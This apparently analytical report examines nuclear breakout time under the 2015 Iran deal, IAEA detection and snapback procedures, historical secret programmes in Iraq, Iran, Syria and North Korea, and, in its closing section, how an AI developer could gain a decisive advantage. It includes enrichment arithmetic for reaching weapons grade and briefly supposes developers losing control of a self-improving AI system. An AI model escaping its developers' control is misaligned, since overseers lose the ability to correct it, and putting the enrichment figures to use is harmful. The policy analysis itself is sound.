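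A larger stock of enriched uranium would have shortened breakout time much more. Heinonen estimated a breakout time of six to seven months for the centrifuges running in early 2015, but three months once he counted Iran's stock of several tonnes enriched to 3.5%. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* that a four-week breakout would require the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges with a 300 kg stock, but about 30,000 with 1,800 kg.

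### Why other estimates were shorter or longer

Some estimates differ because analysts assume different amounts of enrichment work per bomb. The Wisconsin Project, which monitors the spread of nuclear weapons, also estimated one year for 5,060 centrifuges, but starting from natural uranium alone. It calculated that 100,000 separative work units (SWU) could fuel 25 bombs, or only 4,000 SWU each. With the 300 kg stock, its method would give about ten months.

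In March 2015, before the final limits were known, Heinonen estimated a breakout time of nine months with 6,500 centrifuges, or seven to eight months if Iran also kept 500 kg of enriched uranium. Under the final limits of 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg, his assumptions give about ten months. He could not explain the gap between his figures and the American target, and said it was important to know which parameters the United States had used.

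The centrifuge efficiency the parties adopted would give a still shorter breakout time. A paper by the deal's Joint Commission, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2016), rated the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU. But the parties needed that rating to convert advanced centrifuges into IR-1 equivalents in later years, so it is weak evidence of how the machines at Natanz performed day to day.

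Critics also doubted that Iran would stay within the limits while it raced for a bomb. *Coming Up Short*, by the Substack writer strategicsimplicity, assumed that Iran would add two cascades a month. Iran would then have enough 3.67% uranium after seven months and could enrich it to weapons grade in just under two more, for a total of about nine. Harvard's Belfer Center was more pessimistic. It thought Iran could plausibly reinstall all its stored centrifuges within 45 days, as Iran's nuclear chief had warned. Iran would then need four to five months if it used its earlier set of 9,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m, and three months or less if it used every centrifuge.

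Even with the 45 days added, the total is about half the official figure. But Iran would have to break the IAEA's seals and move thousands of machines, which would reveal its intention at the start. The other parties would lose several months of breakout time but have almost no detection delay. Whether they would be worse off depends on how quickly they could respond.

Iran could also begin a breakout less openly. In FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), the physicist David Albright predicted that it would probably start by "feigning problems in the conversion plant" or delaying shipments of enriched uranium abroad. Its enriched uranium stock could then grow well beyond the limit while officials argued over whether the delay was genuine.

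### From bomb material to a bomb

These figures exclude the time needed to build the weapon. Iran would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal, shape the core, assemble it with the explosives and electronics, and fit the weapon to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimated that this would take several months or longer. It added that Iran was unlikely to risk everything on a single untested bomb, and that making material for several would take longer and give others more chance to intervene.

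The extra months Iran would need to turn enriched uranium into a bomb are less useful than they look, because Iran could hide that work more easily than enrichment. A bomb's worth of uranium fits in a few small containers, and shaping the metal doesn't require a large plant. Once the material leaves Natanz, governments may know that Iran is making a bomb but not where to stop it. The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that other states would begin treating Iran as a nuclear power once it could make the material, well before a test.

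A government that plans to bomb the plant or seize the material has to act within the breakout time. One that relies on economic pressure to make Iran give up the bomb afterwards also has the months Iran would need to build it.

### Detecting a violation at Natanz

The deal gave the IAEA several ways to notice a change at a declared plant. Online enrichment monitors on the pipes continuously calculated the enrichment level from the gas pressure and the gamma rays given off by uranium-235. Electronic seals on the stored centrifuges alerted the agency to tampering. Cameras recorded activity between visits, and inspectors could enter the enrichment plants every day. Under a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, they could request access to other parts of a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there.

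If Iran had openly switched to making 90% enriched uranium, inspectors would probably have known within days. Heinonen's estimate of two weeks at worst, made before the final deal, is therefore somewhat cautious. His estimate of three months or more to detect a concealed violation assumed slow laboratory work. The online monitors shortened the wait for a first warning, but not the time Iran could spend disputing it.

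Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, were more optimistic about concealed violations. They thought that an operator secretly removing a little material at a time would need "many years, if not decades" at plants as small as Iran's. The IAEA had designed its methods for much larger plants, where measurement errors can hide a bigger theft. Their estimate is compatible with Heinonen's, which covered how long samples take to reveal higher enrichment. All three authors agree that Iran's better chance lay in a secret plant.

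Slow and open violations were harder to judge. Heinonen cited the interim agreement of November 2013, which should have kept Iran's stock of 3.5% UF6 below 7.5 tonnes. No later IAEA report showed the stock below the limit, but nobody treated this as a breakout. He called the strategy "creep-out". Each step is visible but too small to justify a crisis, so good detection does little to prevent it.

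### Response time and the snapback procedure

Heinonen thought a deal needs a breakout time equal to detection time plus "action time", the time required to bring Iran back into compliance. A breakout time of exactly that length leaves no warning margin. After an open violation, he allowed one or two weeks for the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the agency, to take formal action such as reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. If the violation was concealed, he expected governments to have only three or four months to act.

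Russia or China could veto new Security Council sanctions, so the negotiators designed a procedure called snapback, in which a veto would restore the old sanctions instead of blocking them. A party with a complaint could take it to the deal's Joint Commission for 15 days, then to foreign ministers for 15 more, with an optional advisory panel working in parallel. The commission had five further days to consider the panel's opinion. If the dispute was still open, the party could notify the Security Council. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping sanctions relief in place, which any permanent member could veto. Without that resolution, the old UN sanctions returned automatically.

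The full procedure for restoring UN sanctions took about 65 days. With two weeks for detection and two for the Board, sanctions would return about three months after an open violation, leaving about nine months of a one-year breakout time. If a concealed violation took three months to confirm, sanctions would return in the sixth month.

Sanctions count as a response only if they stop the violation. The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt enrichment and then sanctioned it repeatedly. Iran then installed thousands more centrifuges. Sanctions may have helped persuade it to negotiate, but only after years. A military strike could come within days, so the one-year breakout benchmark left time to decide on a strike and for the threat of one to work.

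JINSA thought breakout times below two months could strain the ability of the United States and its partners to detect a breakout and respond. The Bipartisan Policy Center put the threshold at about one month, which it counted as roughly the length of the dispute procedure. Neither one nor two months is long enough for sanctions to change Iran's mind.

### Whether twelve months was enough

While the talks were still going on, The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* argued that governments would waste most of the 12 months because they would have to produce clear evidence of a violation, agree that it mattered, and then act together. Negotiators who had spent years reaching a deal would be reluctant to find that Iran was breaking it. The article cited a recent dispute over whether Iran had broken the interim agreement by feeding gas into an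 advanced centrifuge. The United States said it had told Iran to stop, and Iran said the tests were allowed and would continue.

Neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements contain the term "non-compliance", and the IAEA's Board of Governors has never agreed on a definition, according to *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. The Board can therefore judge unusual cases on their merits, but governments can argue over each one.

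The Arms Control Association wrote that the deal's realistic aim was to make breakout more difficult and less attractive, and supporters did not claim that it made a bomb impossible. The association thought Iran was extremely unlikely to cheat at plants that inspectors visited every day, and that any attempt would be detected quickly. The one-year breakout time was also several times longer than the two or three months under the interim agreement, so critics who called it too short had to explain how Iran could be kept further from a bomb without a deal. They could answer that tougher negotiators would have left Iran with fewer centrifuges, but nobody could show that Iran would have accepted.

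Both sides were partly right, because they had different violations in mind. Uranium enriched to 90%, which is weapons grade, has no plausible use in Iran's power reactors, so rapid enrichment to that level would leave little doubt about its purpose, and a year would probably be enough to decide on a strike. The disputes in *The National Interest* concerned small, ambiguous steps, for which even several years might not be enough.

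The benchmark also had an end date. US President Barack Obama said before the final deal that by years 13 to 15 breakout times would have shrunk "almost down to zero", as Iran brought in advanced centrifuges. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated from the final text that breakout would take about ten weeks from year 13 and less than three weeks after year 16, in the early 2030s. The Arms Control Association was less worried, because the 300 kg limit would last until year 15 and advanced machines take years to perfect.

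### How the warning margin disappeared, 2018–2025

The margin was gone by 2022. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although IAEA reports had found Iran within its main limits. Iran stayed in the deal but began exceeding its limits in July 2019, when its stock of enriched uranium passed 300 kg and it started enriching above 3.67%. The IAEA confirmed both steps within days, so detection worked as intended.

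In January 2020 Iran declared that its programme no longer faced any operational restrictions. By then it had more than 550 kg of enriched uranium, nearly a quarter of it above 3.67%, according to Defense One. Inspectors still visited every day, but the other parties could not agree on a response. The United States was already applying the sanctions it might have threatened, and the European governments hoped to save the deal. The Europeans used the dispute procedure that month without result. In August the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions, but most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal.

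In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It also stopped following a rule requiring it to tell the agency about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitors. Inspectors could still check the declared plants in person, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

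Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021 and was replacing its IR-1s with machines several times as productive. Albright and his colleagues found that the replacement had sped up after a three-year lull, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2022) later wrote in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran's breakout time "remains at zero".

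A breakout time of zero is correct if it is measured against the IAEA's significant quantity, because uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%, so about 42 kg enriched to 60% is enough. Other estimates count the time needed to reach 90%. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran would need about 12 days.

By the same formula, enriching 42 to 49 kg of uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 60 to 120 SWU, depending on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails. That is 1% to 3% of the work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium, which is why so little time remained. A single cascade of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing 5 SWU a year (Heinonen's figure for the IR-2m), would need four to seven weeks. With 1,300 such machines, it would take about three to seven days, plus the time to rearrange the pipes and fill the cascades.

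Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's website, estimated that Iran would have 1,300 spare advanced centrifuges if it had made 10% more than it installed at declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025. It is unknown whether Iran made any spares, because inspectors had lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

With a breakout time of one week, inspectors would have to detect a sprint within a day or two, and governments would have to strike within the week. In the last year that its inspection system in Iran was working, the IAEA visited Iranian facilities almost daily. That was often enough to catch an open sprint, but it left too little time for any response that needed a vote.

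The European governments' right to use snapback was due to expire in October 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Security Council on 28 August that year. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, and a week later Russia and China failed to win a six-month delay. The sanctions returned as scheduled on the night of 27 September.

The 30-day mechanism worked, but it came six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and two months after war had damaged the plants. Measured from July 2019, the response took more than five times as long as the breakout time the deal had provided. Iran disputes that its steps were violations, saying the American withdrawal released it from its commitments.

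### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking three nuclear sites. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

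The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes must have lengthened breakout time from the plants inspectors knew about, because fewer centrifuges still work. They also ended the inspections, so outsiders can no longer calculate that breakout time.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg at up to 60%. Reuters reported in February 2026, in a story carried by ThePrint, that the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA and Western governments believed then that most of it was intact, and diplomats have said that much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images showed regular traffic around a tunnel entrance, but the agency could not tell from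 them whether anyone had moved the uranium.

Attempts to restore inspections failed. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, then agreed with the agency in Cairo that September on how inspectors could return. On 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board demanded a full account of the enriched uranium stock, Iran terminated the Cairo agreement. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its verification work again. Since then, inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station but none of the enrichment plants.

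Iran has told the IAEA that it has an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have never seen it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, whether it works or whether it holds any uranium. If Iran ran even a few cascades there and fed them some of its 60% enriched uranium, it could produce enough material for a bomb in weeks, and the agency would have no routine way to notice.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors have not reported finding a diversion, but by then they had not checked the 60% enriched uranium for 17 months. The IAEA's usual goal for highly enriched uranium was one month. The United States was offering $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, which suggests it could learn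 little from outside.

The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) described a Council response as unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can each veto action. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the committee responsible for the restored UN sanctions was not functioning.

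Iran says that it cannot safely admit inspectors to sites under threat of attack, and that information from inspections could help its enemies choose targets. On 29 November 2026 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Western governments reply that Iran's safeguards agreement is still binding. That month Iran's foreign minister called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line", according to *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran. At the start of December the uranium was still unaccounted for, and the two sides had not agreed on a date for inspectors to return.

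## Nuclear sites built in secret: Iraq, Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar

Iran began building both of its declared enrichment plants in secret. Iraq, Syria and North Korea also worked on hidden nuclear sites while they belonged to the NPT. Outsiders took between one and nine years to get convincing evidence of these projects. As far as anyone can tell, they always had it before the hidden plant could have made a significant quantity of nuclear material (8 kg for plutonium).

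The delays below are measured from the start of work. The dates for Syria and North Korea come mostly from American officials, who had seen more evidence than anyone else but chose what to release.

| | Iraq (Tarmiya) | Iran (Natanz) | Iran (Fordow) | Syria (al-Kibar) | North Korea (enrichment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 1982 (research), 1987 (plant) | 2001 | 2002, resumed 2006 | 2001 | about 2000 |
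| First suspicion | 1988, of centrifuges only | late 2001 | some years before 2009 | by 2006 | by 2002 |
| Convincing evidence | June 1991 | mid-2002 | 2009 | spring 2007 | 2002 |
| Public disclosure | mid-1991 | August 2002 | September 2009 | April 2008 | October 2002 |
| Inspectors' confirmation | July 1991 | February 2003 | October 2009 | 2011 | none |
| Planned completion | first bomb in 1991 | pilot plant in 2003 | 2011 | late 2007 | mid-2000s |
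| Detection delay | 9 years (4 from the plant contract) | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 7 years | about 6 years | about 2 years |

### Iraq's electromagnetic programme

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. In 1982 its scientists began work on electromagnetic isotope separation, a method the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different places. In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997). A year later Iraq formally decided to build a bomb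 and set the summer of 1991 as the target for the first one.

Western governments had some suspicions about Iraq. *Early Western Assessments*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Iraq had been trying to buy centrifuge parts in Europe since mid-1988 at the latest. Analysts thought a bomb unlikely before 1995 without major foreign help. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, they discounted electromagnetic separation because the Americans had found it slow and inefficient in the 1940s. In *Iraq's calutrons*, the physicist Gsponer (2001) says he worked out Iraq's plan in 1979, but he wrote his report on it only in 1995, so his claim is hard to check. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list had two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

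American planners took Tarmiya for a possible centrifuge or missile plant, and a diverted aircraft hit it with a few rockets. Davis and Kay (1992), who both served on the inspection teams, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that hundreds of people then rushed to remove equipment, which showed how important the building was. After the ceasefire, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in Iraq. In May, the first team found that Tarmiya's electricity supply was far too large for the transformer factory Iraq claimed was there. During that visit, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic project.

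Reconnaissance pictures then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs, which turned out to be magnet parts. On 28 June 1991 inspectors arrived without notice at a military camp near Fallujah. Guards held them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the camp and photographed the convoy while under fire. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes on 7 July.

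The IAEA had inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, where this work began, twice a year throughout the 1980s. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, says the declared areas covered not much more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and had no routine right to look in the other buildings. The agency could have demanded a special inspection but had never done so anywhere, and no government had asked for one in Iraq. Its directors refused to work with intelligence agencies. Iraq left nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium out of its reports. The Iraqis avoided equipment that might attract attention and ordered the iron for their magnets from European foundries in a rough shape that did not reveal its purpose.

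Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Tarmiya had room for 70 separators, which together were designed to make 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Only eight were running when the Gulf War bombing started, and Iraq had made about 600 g of uranium, enriched to an average of 4%. On these figures, the inspectors had their evidence one to two years before Iraq could have had a bomb. But they got it because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had led to the war. Without the invasion, they would probably have gone on visiting a quarter of Tuwaitha twice a year, and Iraq could easily have had a bomb before they had the evidence.

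Iraq also had a faster plan. In mid-August 1990 its leaders ordered engineers to build a bomb within six months from the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. According to FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the unused fuel contained about 12.6 kg of uranium-235, half a significant quantity, and the used fuel contained another 35.6 kg that would have been hard to extract quickly. The engineers were months behind schedule when bombing destroyed their equipment. Inspectors learned of the plan only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. The detection delay for this plan, which used declared material, was therefore five years, compared with a planned breakout time of six months.

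### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began building at Natanz in 2001, according to Iran Watch. The journalist Mark Hibbs reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. The public first heard of the site on 14 August 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington (Gerami and Goldschmidt 2012). Lewis (2007), an arms control specialist, points out that by Hibbs's account the United States had given the IAEA the site's coordinates some weeks earlier, although the exiles usually get the credit for exposing Natanz. The exiles misidentified the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Corey Hinderstein, an analyst at a Washington institute, was the first to identify it publicly as a centrifuge plant, in December.

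The IAEA's director general visited Natanz on 21 February 2003, after a visit planned for December had been postponed. He saw about 164 centrifuges running and parts for about 1,000 more, according to the Arms Control Association (2003). Iranian officials said they would start operating the plant within weeks.

Routine inspections had missed Natanz because nothing obliged Iran to show it. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived (Carnegie Endowment, 2003), so the secret construction broke no rule if no uranium had yet gone in. But Iran had broken other rules, and later in 2003 the IAEA's governors expressed concern at the number of times Iran had failed to report material and facilities. Iran had not declared uranium that China supplied in 1991, a violation that went unnoticed for 12 years.

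The pilot plant was to have about 1,000 centrifuges. At the IR-1's output of 0.79 to 0.9 SWU a year, it would have needed five to six years to enrich natural uranium for one bomb, so the warning came early. No response stopped the project, however. Iran suspended enrichment for a time under European pressure, then began enriching in the large underground hall in 2007. By June 2025 the hall held more than 18,400 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* (2025). After the site was detected, Iran declared it and inspectors could watch it, but it still shortened Iran's breakout time.

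Iran then built Fordow, a smaller plant dug into a mountain near Qom. Western diplomats said that work began in 2002, paused in 2004 and resumed in 2006, according to Antiwar.com's *Diplomats*. Iran disclosed the plant to the IAEA in a letter on 21 September 2009, and four days later the United States, Britain and France announced that they had already known about it. American officials said they had watched the site for years but had needed firmer information to be sure of its purpose, since a tunnel has many uses. They thought Iran had disclosed the plant because it knew it had been caught. Common Dreams (2009), a left-wing American news site, argued instead that American intelligence did not know why Iran had written the letter, and that Iran may have come to fear an air attack less than it had in 2007.

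Inspectors visited Fordow in October 2009 and found the plant unfinished. Iran planned to complete it in 2011 with about 3,000 centrifuges. If these were IR-1s, they would have needed 21 to 24 months to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb, or about eight or nine months if they started with 3.67% enriched uranium from Natanz. Even on the faster route, the other parties had more than two years before Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb there.

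### Al-Kibar and North Korea

In 2001 Syria began building a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in its eastern desert. By 2006 American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. The builders had hidden its shape under a false roof and walls and had put up no fences or air defences that might attract attention. The convincing evidence was a set of photographs from inside, which Israel obtained in spring 2007 and which showed a reactor core much like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

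Israel destroyed the building at al-Kibar on 6 September 2007, when the reactor was close to starting. The reactor would have produced roughly 25 megawatts of heat. A reactor of this kind makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so one significant quantity, 8 kg, would have taken about a year of continuous running. Syria would then have had to cool the fuel and extract the plutonium in a separate plant, which nobody has found, so the first significant quantity was at least a year and a half away. But a government that meant to bomb the reactor had to do so before it started, because bombing a running reactor would have scattered radioactive material.

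Syria belonged to the NPT, but inspectors had no reason to visit an empty stretch of desert. The United States told the IAEA about the reactor only in April 2008, seven months after the strike. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Their samples still contained particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

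Detection did not prevent North Korea from building a bomb. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had frozen its plutonium programme, and inspectors monitored its reactor at Yongbyon. In October 2002 American diplomats accused it of secretly enriching uranium. The CIA told Congress the next month that the effort was about two years old, and that a plant could be making enough material for two or more weapons a year by mid-decade. The United States and its allies stopped supplying fuel oil under the agreement. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and extracted plutonium from its stored fuel. It tested a plutonium bomb in October 2006.

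The evidence came early enough, but it concerned the slower of North Korea's two routes, and the response ended the freeze on the faster one. Supporters of the American decision argue that North Korea was already cheating and would have broken out anyway. The evidence also did not include a location. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear site, but outsiders had not known it was there.

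### Why years of delay were often survivable

In most of these cases the violator was even slower than the inspectors, because it had to develop and build the plant first. Iraq installed its separators at about one a month from January 1990, a rate that would have put the seventieth in place near the end of 1995. Secrecy also slowed Iraq, which gave up at least one enrichment method partly for fear that the purchases would attract attention.

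A satellite can see a 175-megawatt substation like the one Tarmiya needed, but Davis and Kay noted that 1,000 or more centrifuges, enough for several bombs a year by their estimate, are relatively easy to conceal. A state that already has highly enriched uranium, as Iran does, can also skip nearly all of the slow part of enrichment.

### The Additional Protocol and the 2015 deal

The IAEA's main remedy after Iraq was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its governors approved in May 1997. Under the older agreements, inspectors mostly checked whether a state's declarations were accurate, and the protocol helps them judge whether the declarations are also complete. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear work, including research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can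 take samples there.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so it is weakest in the states where it is most needed. Iran built Natanz before signing it, and Syria never brought one into force. Iran applied the protocol from late 2003 to early 2006, and again under the 2015 deal until February 2021.

The 2015 deal also covered the materials and parts that a hidden plant would need. The IAEA was to monitor Iran's uranium from its mines and mills for 25 years, and its production of centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20. Iran could buy certain equipment with nuclear uses only through a channel that the other parties supervised. To cheat, Iran would have had to hide a uranium mine and a centrifuge factory as well as an enrichment plant, and a mistake at any of them could have exposed the others.

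The deal added a procedure with a time limit for access to suspect sites, which Alterman examines in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*. The IAEA first had to tell Iran its concerns and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the process from then on could take up to 24 days. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, the European Union and the six powers each had one vote, so the Western members could win without Russia and China.

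Critics had wanted inspections "anytime, anyplace" and thought 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. Alterman, writing for an Israeli research institute, found a bigger weakness: the deal set no deadline for Iran's first answers. Iran could delay the start of the 24 days by asking for details or pleading that the site was remote. Only the IAEA could start the procedure, so a government could not force an inspection alone. It could, however, go straight to the dispute process that led to the return of sanctions, without an inspection.

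The deal's supporters answered that the Additional Protocol has no timetable for settling a refusal, so the 24 days limited a delay that might otherwise have been indefinite. They also argued that uranium is very hard to clean up. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and a swipe of a cloth can pick up particles too small to see. Ernest Moniz, the physicist who was then US energy secretary, often made this argument.

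In February 2003, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones*, Iran told the IAEA that it had made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran but had never enriched uranium there. It then kept inspectors from taking samples for months and renovated the building. When inspectors took samples that August, they found enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium.

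Traces can reveal only work that used nuclear material. A state can shape explosives, test detonators or run computer simulations of a bomb without leaving any uranium behind. A hidden data centre would also leave no comparable traces once its owner had moved the chips. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a weapon at Parchin, a military base, and asked for access in early 2012. It got samples in September 2015, after Iran had rebuilt much of the site. They contained two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to prove anything.

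Weeks after the deal, a Bloomberg column reported that American intelligence had seen bulldozers at Parchin again. A columnist in Common Dreams (2015) suspected a politicised leak like those before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Programmes nobody has found

All the delays above come from discovered programmes. A programme that is still hidden has no detection date and can't be included in the average, so if any exist, the true delays are longer than the table suggests. The IAEA has never been able to rule out hidden programmes. Even after years of intrusive inspection in Iraq, it said it could not give absolute assurance that no easily concealed items, such as centrifuge parts, remained.

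A state that finishes a bomb usually wants its enemies to know. North Korea is the only NPT member to have revealed since 1991 that it built one in breach of its promises, which is some evidence that no other member has done so in secret. Suspicion can also be wrong. In October 2002 Albright wrote that the absence of inspectors since 1998 raised deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress towards nuclear weapons. After the invasion, American searchers found that Iraq had not restarted its programme.

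Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how concealment might fare against detection over the next ten years, using the known cases to help set the starting point. Allison and Herzog counted four secret programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024 (Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea), or about 0.12 a year. Without Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, the rate is 0.06, and they assumed 0.05 new attempts a year. This estimate is based on discoveries, so if outsiders find only half of all secret programmes, the true rate is twice as high. It also depends on what counts as a programme. Allison and Herzog leave out Libya, which bought centrifuges in secret and gave them up in 2003.

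The model gives concealment a score of 20 today and detection a score of 50. Concealment grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120 as artificial intelligence, 3D printing and other tools make secret work easier. Detection improves in two small steps, to 59. If the gap is the concealment score minus the detection score, then

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

Allison and Herzog ran the model with concealment initially doubling every 36, 25 or 7 months. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years was 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 respectively, which means a 16%, 23% or 33% chance of at least one. Large early spending on detection cut the expected number almost to zero in the slowest case and to 0.13 in the middle case, but only to 0.39 in the fastest. If more states also tried because concealment was far ahead of detection, the expected number in the fastest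 case rose to 1.44 without the extra spending and 0.90 with it.

The result depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. In the slowest case this happens after 6.3 years. Multiplying the remaining 3.7 years by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90% chance of escaping notice gives 0.17 expected undetected attempts. Concealment must eventually overtake detection because its maximum score is higher than any score detection can reach in any scenario. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction.

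The model's estimate for the present looks too optimistic. With today's scores, its formula gives a chance of detection above 99.99%, although Iraq hid its programme for nine years, until a war exposed it. The model also leaves out detection delay. It treats each attempt as either detected or not, so it cannot show whether the evidence would arrive in the second year of construction or a month before the first bomb.

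## How long an AI violator would need to gain a decisive advantage

AI has no agreed threshold equivalent to the 25 kg of uranium-235 used to define Iran's breakout time. A fixed amount of compute would not work as a threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. A test score would not work either, because a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead the violator is and what it can do with its lead.

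An estimate of breakout time has to cover three stages. In the acquisition stage, the violator obtains a model capable enough to be dangerous. In the acceleration stage, it uses that model to speed up its own AI research and build much stronger models. In the conversion stage, it turns the strongest model into a military, cyber or economic advantage that others cannot reverse.

### Stages a violator could skip

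Like Iran in 2025, a developer that already runs a dangerous model has done most of the work. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks and "High" for AI self-improvement under its safety rules, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for self-improvement. A developer with such a model has finished acquisition, and so has anyone who steals its weights.

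Other violators have to train a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company with chips, data and staff in place can apparently finish a new model every month or two, although the runs may have overlapped, so each may have taken longer than that. A project that started from nothing, or had to hide, would need longer.

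A violator can skip acceleration if its model can already do the harm the violator intends, such as breaking into computer networks. Conversion is unnecessary if the danger is an AI system that its developers cannot control, because they could lose control of it inside their own data centre while the research was still speeding up.

### Task length and the limits of measuring it

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, tracks progress by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which it succeeds about half the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 she forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already put Anthropic's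 Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set contained few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them.

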